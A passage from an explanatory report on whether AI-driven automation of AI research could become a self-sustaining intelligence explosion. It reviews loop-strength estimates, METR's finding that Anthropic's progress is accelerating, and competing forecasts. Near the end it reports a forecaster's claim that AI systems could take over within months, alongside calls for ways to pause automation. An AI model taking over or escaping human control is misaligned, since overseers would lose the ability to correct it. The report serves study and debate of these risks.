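| One-time rise | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 15 | 29 | 38 | 50 |

After the second year, nobody could tell from the scores which of these situations the company was in. A jump like the second year's could come from staff adopting coding agents, which can happen only once. No leading company has held its inputs constant to find out, so researchers have to estimate the loop's strength from its parts.

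### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues made a very rough estimate of this kind in September 2026 by putting numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the product of three factors to exceed one.

The first factor is the return to research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers and experimental compute have both grown at about that rate. Since efficiency and effort grow at the same rate, the return is 1.

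The second is how strongly capability responds to efficiency, which they put at 6.5. This figure depends on their unit of capability, the exponential of the ECI. It means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 points to the ECI.

There is almost no direct evidence of how strongly research effort responds to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the response would have to be for the loop to be strong enough. They get 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

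For comparison, they estimate how much productivity has risen per point since coding agents appeared. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%.

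The gap between 9% and 15% is larger than it looks because the gains compound. Over 15 points, 9% a point multiplies productivity by 3.6, and 15% a point multiplies it by 8.1. Without rounding, the second figure is 10, which is also how much research effort has to multiply to keep up the pace if the return is 1. This is because a 15-point gain corresponds to algorithms that are ten times as efficient, and with that return the next doubling of efficiency takes ten times as much work as before.

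Multiplying the three factors gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. AI's help therefore offsets a little over half of the slowdown that comes from ideas getting harder to find. More people and more chips have to offset the rest.

### Inputs that could change the answer

Plausible changes to a single input move the result a long way, in one case across the threshold:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
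| --- | --- |
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year instead of 3× | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 2.1× a year instead of 3× | 0.38 |
| Staff became twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is a third of research | 0.19 |

The second row uses Ho's estimate of algorithmic progress, and would mean the loop is already strong enough. But if growing compute produced much of that progress, the row overstates the return to research.

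The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. If agents account for a tenth of research spending and their compute grows 100-fold in a year while everything else grows threefold, research effort grows about 4.3-fold. If algorithms still improve only threefold, the return to research falls from 1 to 0.76.

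The last row matters because the staff surveys cover people's own work, and labour is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, making labour four times as productive raises research output only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per ECI point. To raise research output by 15% per point, labour would have to become about 52% more productive with each point. Labour's share should grow as companies spend more on AI researchers, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

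Averaging over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had raised productivity only 1.2-fold and the last eight 3.3-fold, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last eight would have averaged about 16%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, expects a sudden change in AI research like the one in mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years.

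The data are also mismatched, because the fourfold gain comes from people using Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to a different model, Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The evidence that it was getting stronger is better than the evidence that it was not yet self-sustaining, because the inputs are too uncertain to rule out a strength above one.

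### Naam's estimate of a much weaker loop

The loop would need to be about 1.8 times as strong as it is today to sustain itself, based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues. Naam (2026) uses their model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concludes that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. He still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies.

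Naam's range can be reconstructed from a second method that Cunningham and colleagues offer for estimating the response of research effort to capability. It multiplies two numbers:

- **The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.** Companies do not publish this. Suppose it is 10%.
- **The value of a more capable AI researcher compared with more copies of the old one.** Cunningham and colleagues derive a value of 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier studies. This means that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more copies.

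The product is 0.015 to 0.03. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.1 to 0.2, which is 5 to 10 times too weak. Naam may have used other inputs. Counting only labour gives a similar range. The strength of 0.19 in the table above is about five times too weak, and halving the reported productivity gain makes it about eleven times too weak.

The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how much of research AI is assumed to affect. Cunningham and colleagues apply the fourfold gain to all of it, which they acknowledge is generous. The spending method counts AI researchers only in proportion to what they cost, which could give them too little weight. Spending shares are a good guide to an input's value only if a company has already found the best mix of inputs, and a company that has just increased its use of agents 100-fold is probably still adjusting. The figure of 0.15 to 0.3 is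 also weak, since it combines studies of different tasks and older models.

By the spending method, the loop could hardly reach the threshold at a return of 1. Even at the upper value of 0.3, half of all research spending would have to go to running AI researchers. At the lower value, the whole budget would fall just short.

Naam also argues that AI research has diminishing returns at every step. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he extends the argument to agents working in parallel, saying that more agents can get through many problems faster but can't solve problems that are much harder. Noahpinion reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration already allows for diminishing returns, so they rule it out only if they are steep enough.

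Steepness is hard to judge from a fitted curve because the curve's shape depends on the axes. When the ECI is plotted against compute, the curve flattens, since each further 15 points requires ten times as much compute. The same scores form a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the exponential of the ECI bends upwards against compute. None of these shapes shows whether a better model contributes enough to research. The product of the three factors avoids this problem because it is the same in any unit of capability.

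The same objection applies to curves for groups of agents if they show the percentage of problems solved. Such a curve has to level off before 100%, even if more agents would still help on other problems. Naam compares experiments with theoretical models at 100 agents and again at a billion. The second comparison depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the range of the experiments, and he says he expects to revise these results as data come in.

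### What the criticality model adds

Neither calculation separates what AI could contribute to research from what a company manages to use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* does so by splitting the feedback in its reproduction number into two parts:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The potential gain is how much a more capable AI could raise later research productivity. The share that gets through is the fraction of that gain left after review, testing and deployment. If the potential gain is 1.6 times the rate at which research gets harder, but only half of it gets through, the reproduction number is 0.8 and gains fade. If the company then clears its review queues and three quarters gets through, the number rises to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, even though the AI itself has not improved.

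In the simplest version of this model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because a faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner. So fast progress is poor evidence that the loop sustains itself. In practice, more chips could raise the reproduction number by shortening the queue for experiments and letting a larger share of them run.

A company could also cross the threshold for a self-sustaining loop without noticing. Suppose that, with no feedback from AI, a small advantage in research ability would shrink to 37% of its size in a year, and that a gain in research ability takes six months to produce a better model. Under the paper's equation, an advantage then grows by about 7% a year if the reproduction number is 1.1, and shrinks by about 7% a year if it is 0.9. At 1.1, the advantage would take more than ten years to double. Ordinary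 variation between models would hide the difference between the two cases.

The model does not show which side of the threshold the industry is on. Nobody has measured its three inputs, and the paper describes its simulations as demonstrations rather than forecasts. The model's main use is to identify two things to measure that a steep benchmark curve does not show: how much difference each new AI model makes to the work on the next one, and how much harder that work has become.

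### What METR's finding changes

METR completed its assessment after these estimates came out. It found that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That makes one part of Naam's case out of date, because he wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration.

The finding also suggests that algorithmic progress has sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so better algorithms and data probably produced most of the extra 14 points a year. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, 14 points equal an 8.6-fold gain in efficiency. If Anthropic's algorithms had been improving threefold a year, they would now be improving about 26-fold a year, or three times as many doublings.

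A loop below the threshold could still cause an acceleration this large. Suppose that adding people and chips would make algorithms three times as efficient each year without any help from AI, and that the loop has a strength of 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency then improves the AI researchers enough to produce another half a doubling, which produces another quarter, and so on. The total, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, approaches 2, so efficiency eventually doubles twice as often and grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. If the company stops adding people and chips, progress slows.

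| Strength of the loop | Eventual rate of algorithmic progress, compared with no help from AI |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop well short of sustaining itself. It fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues better than Naam's, since Naam's strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up algorithmic progress by at most a quarter. But the rates in the table are long-run values, and METR measured a change over about a year. If staff gained a great deal from adopting coding agents that year, progress could have sped up sharply even with a weak loop, and the effect would not repeat.

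METR's result does not show whether the return to research has changed, because the public version does not report how much research effort grew. If effort also grew 26-fold in the year, the return is still 1. If it grew tenfold, the return is about 1.4, and each ECI point would have to add only 11% to research productivity instead of 15%. Even then, the calculation would be less reliable than before, because the formula assumes steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the formula to hold if self-improvement changes the pace, and list this as a problem for future work.

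The reported gains for individual staff do not show a stronger response to each new model either. They rose from four times in March 2026 to about twelve times in October. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's scores would have risen by about 17 points over those seven months, so each point added about 7% to the reported gain, slightly less than the 9% estimated for the earlier period. Even taken at face value, the October answers do not reach the threshold.

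Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that an OpenAI employee and a Google DeepMind employee, both speaking for themselves, criticised METR's finding. Their objections were that the public evidence lacked rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's answer covers only training compute, so faster growth in the compute used for experiments and agents could still have contributed to the acceleration. An acceleration that depends on buying more compute every year is not self-sustaining.

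Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR changed its view of these obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion. The public cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

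### Data that would decide it

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside AI companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much their models contribute to research (for example, the share of technical advances that AI produced).

A randomised trial would be the most direct way to measure how research effort responds to capability. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR would find a comparison of the same researchers with and without AI extremely informative, though such a trial is hard to organise. Comparing an older model with a newer one would be more useful for testing the 15% threshold. If the models were only one point apart, variation between projects could easily hide a 15% difference. If they were five points apart, the newer model would have to double research output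 to meet the threshold (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), which is much easier to detect. The trial would have to measure the results of whole projects, including the wait for experiments, because a gain in coding speed could be lost later.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures that companies could track without a trial. These include the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how a company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labour. Other measures concern human oversight, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how many defects turn up in its work. Defects also affect the strength of the loop, because work that fails a later check does not improve the next model.

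| Measure | Would support a self-sustaining loop | Would undercut it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research gain per ECI point | Near or above 15%, and larger with each new model | Well below 15% and no longer rising |
| Algorithmic efficiency compared with research effort | Efficiency doubles more often than effort | Effort doubles much more often than efficiency |
| Number of researchers | Progress speeds up while staff numbers stay flat | Progress slows whenever hiring slows |
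| Division of compute | Progress speeds up as agents get a larger share, with total compute flat | Agents get a larger share but spend it waiting for experiments |
| Capital's share of research spending | Rises because agents do more of the work | Rises because each experiment costs more |
| Researchers' time | Moves from coding to choosing and interpreting experiments | Moves from coding to checking and repairing AI's work |
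| Share of technical advances produced by AI | Rises for advances that improve full-scale models | Rises only for small, easily checked improvements |

Chan and colleagues stress that no measure is reliable alone. A rise in capital's share, for example, could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that experiments have become a bottleneck. Knowing how compute is divided would help to distinguish the two.

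A few weeks of records of how researchers spend their time could help settle what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means. Kwa calculates that if code is of little use without other work to go with it, AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast. Researchers would then spend only about a third as much time on code as before (8 ÷ 23), freeing a great deal of time for other work. If AI made coding only six times as fast, they would have to spend a third more time on it to produce eight times as much.

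Companies may refuse to publish some of these figures because they are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to auditors or governments, and perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can already use public sources to roughly estimate staff numbers and how companies divide their compute.

Competitors would learn much less from growth rates than from the methods that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. If a company reported that in one year its research effort had grown sixfold and its algorithmic efficiency ninefold, anyone could calculate a return to research of about 1.2 without learning which algorithms had improved. Several years of such figures would also show whether the return was falling as the easier ideas ran out.

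## What do forecasters expect from the loop?

AI companies do not publish the figures that would show how strong the loop is, so forecasters have to assume them. They typically start with an estimate of how much AI speeds up research today, add a rule for how the speed-up grows as models improve, and calculate when AI will reach some milestone. Small differences in the rule can move the predicted date by years.

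### AI 2027, graded and revised

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast, is a story about how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might go from the agents of 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In January 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithms improve three times as fast as they would without AI. By March, the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that writes code better than any person. In the story, these equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because research involves more than coding. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a successor that is better than any human at AI research and thinks about 50 times as fast. Algorithms then improve 50 times as fast, making about a year's normal progress in a week.

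The scenario assumes a severe shortage of chips for experiments. Running at 50 times human speed, 300,000 copies do as much thinking as 15 million people. If OpenBrain had 3,000 human researchers, that would be 5,000 times as much research labour, yet the scenario assumes only a 50-fold speed-up. Redwood Research's conversion between labour and progress would give about 30-fold, though this stretches it far beyond the gains it was meant for. The scenario's multipliers also apply only to algorithms, and AI progress as a whole speeds up less because part of it comes from adding chips.

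*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, gives roughly August 2027 to November 2028.

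The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction had pulled this average up. The reply was that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. But revenue shows how useful AI is to customers, and the loop depends on how useful it is to AI researchers.

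The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecast from the start, and they have moved their dates several times since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the time horizon he thought such a system needed, at 80% success, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

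Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any horizon would be enough. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate the uplift that AI gives to software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder keeps doubling at regular intervals. An uplift of 2 would then grow to 3, 5 and 9 over three doublings.

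### An explosion driven by software

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues made the most prominent recent case for an intelligence explosion. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They expect AI to take over much more of AI research within a few years, and think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. Since 2024, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months. If that continued, AI would be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

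Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce that automation would create by counting tokens. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 when doing work that would take a human researcher a day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

How fast progress accelerates depends on the return to research, r. The paper uses estimates by Ho and Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. At the average of these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

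This calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling them only doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take almost two years. More seriously, these estimates all fall below the threshold of one when Ho and Whitfill adjust them for fixed experimental compute. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the initial jump in speed that Eth and Davidson expect at full automation.

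Chan and colleagues concede four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as long training runs. They say that the evidence on compute is mixed and that there is no direct evidence on slow steps. They expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. AI research may suffer less from this shortage than biology, because agents can test a change to an algorithm quickly and learn from the result. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that Chan and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain. They still want governments to require reports on automation and to prepare ways of pausing it, because there may be no time to do so later.

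### A spurt that meets bottlenecks

Other forecasters accept that progress has sped up but expect the acceleration to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by moving another 9% across, but a company that already uses half can only double it by moving the rest across. Even with this slowdown, the essay's median forecast is three years to human-level AI.

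Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* is less definite. It says that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, or need explosively growing resources, but that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. It describes the "evaluation problem" as one of the most plausible obstacles. To keep improving, AI systems need feedback that is fast, reliable and more discerning than any human's, and nobody knows how to produce this for intelligence in general. The paper calls for research into "recursive improvement scaling laws", which could predict from early data where improvement will level off.

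Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes a similar argument by asking what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. An improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement, and a model cannot produce equally good signals for every part of its design. Salvaggio compares agents copied from one model to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. He cites the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents failed to change direction when their approach wasn't working.

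The objection to the word "self" is easy to answer, since *From AGI to ASI* uses it only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. The point about signals is stronger. But the loop does not require a fully enclosed system, because people at AI companies still supply judgement where automatic checks fail. How much they slow the loop depends on how often they have to step in.

### Gradual acceleration and normal technology

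On the gradual view, AI speeds up research a little more each year, at a rate set by the supply of chips and the money to buy them. Revenue is therefore one indicator to watch. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth could accelerate like this even if no single company's growth did. Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold. Their total grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster company makes up a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown at roughly these rates, respectively, and Todd asks whether Anthropic can sustain its own.

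Naam, who also expects slower change, estimates the gap between benchmark results and real work. After adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal company tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the gap between METR's tests and typical internal tasks is only two- or threefold and does not seem to be growing rapidly. It also finds that on software tasks that take little effort or expense to check, horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. The two analyses use different tasks and success rates, but together they suggest that no single time horizon describes what AI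 can do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They argue that organisations take years to change how they work, and that people have to test a new system in real conditions before trusting it where mistakes have serious consequences. In their view, even human-level AI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt.

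An explosion inside one company would not contradict this claim about adoption. Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation still take time. AI could also change the economy a great deal without an explosion. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years, even if the best models stopped improving. Lower prices remove one obstacle to adoption, but they do not make organisations change or test any faster.

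### What 25 researchers said

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, most of them at leading AI companies or universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

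Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like a crackpot. One company scientist, however, expected gradual change and rejected the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start one day.

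Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interview these 25, ten of whom they recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already thought the subject important were probably more likely to accept, so the 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The reasons participants gave are more useful. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is the evaluation problem again.

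### After METR's assessment

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which led many forecasters to revise their forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This speedup had previously been estimated to be further behind the scenario's predictions than any other measure, so either it grew extremely fast in 2026 or the earlier estimate, the new one or both are poor.

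The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Several methods give similar dates:

| What the forecast extrapolates | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI's judgement about research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
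| Uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on the same few measurements from Anthropic. The last row also depends on a model that, three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November, even in its most aggressive version. Keeping only the simulations that match this speed-up assumes that the model is sound and that events have followed one of its unlikely paths. Lifland and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

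Other forecasters also changed their minds. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that Paul Christiano said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a much smaller speed-up this year, said he had been seriously wrong and saw METR's report as strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a trend-breaking breakthrough. thezvi considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome.

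The main reasons to extrapolate are that the acceleration has lasted through several models and that a forecast for late 2027 does not need it to increase. METR found no clear bottleneck for the next year, and said the evidence Anthropic redacted made METR take the doubling more seriously. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced.

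However, the finding covers one company, about one year and mainly tasks with clear answers. When Toby Ord allows for a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, he gets a trend only 1.4 times as steep as before. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress would slow when spending slowed.

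Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the starting figures. Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI had sped up progress to 1.2 times its pace without AI in May and 1.7 times in November. Under their August method, the amount above 1 (0.2, then 0.7) doubles every 3.3 months, and progress becomes ten times as fast in November 2027. If the November figure were 1.4 instead, the doubling time would be six months and progress would reach that speed in early 2029. METR's uncertainty range easily includes both 1.4 and 1.7.

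80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected timelines shortened after OpenAI's first reasoning models, lengthened in 2025 and shortened again in early 2026, while AI steadily became more useful. Forecasters should change their dates when they get better evidence, but several changes in two years suggest that the dates are not very reliable.

### Where the forecasts part

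Much of the disagreement is about research judgement, the ability to choose what to study. The forecasts for 2027 assume that AI's judgement will keep improving along a trend. Salvaggio and many of the interviewed researchers doubt that success on tasks with clear answers will produce such judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal results give the optimists some support, because the best model chose experiments better than human experts did, but only on problems with a clear score.

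Forecasters also disagree about how much extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months depends on r staying well above one without more chips, whereas in the gradual view, progress can be only about as fast as companies can buy chips. People who see AI as a normal technology think the date a superhuman AI researcher arrives matters less than how long everyone else takes to use what it produces.

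Some of the forecasters work for companies that would profit if investors believed them. OpenAI and Anthropic employees helped write the September paper, and everyone who wrote *From AGI to ASI* worked at Google DeepMind. Salvaggio notes that METR's report came out just before Anthropic's sale of shares, which aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment for the report. A commercial interest does not make a forecast wrong, and warnings of disaster could also bring regulation that costs these companies money.

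Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a forecast that will soon be easy to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered this unlikely but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.
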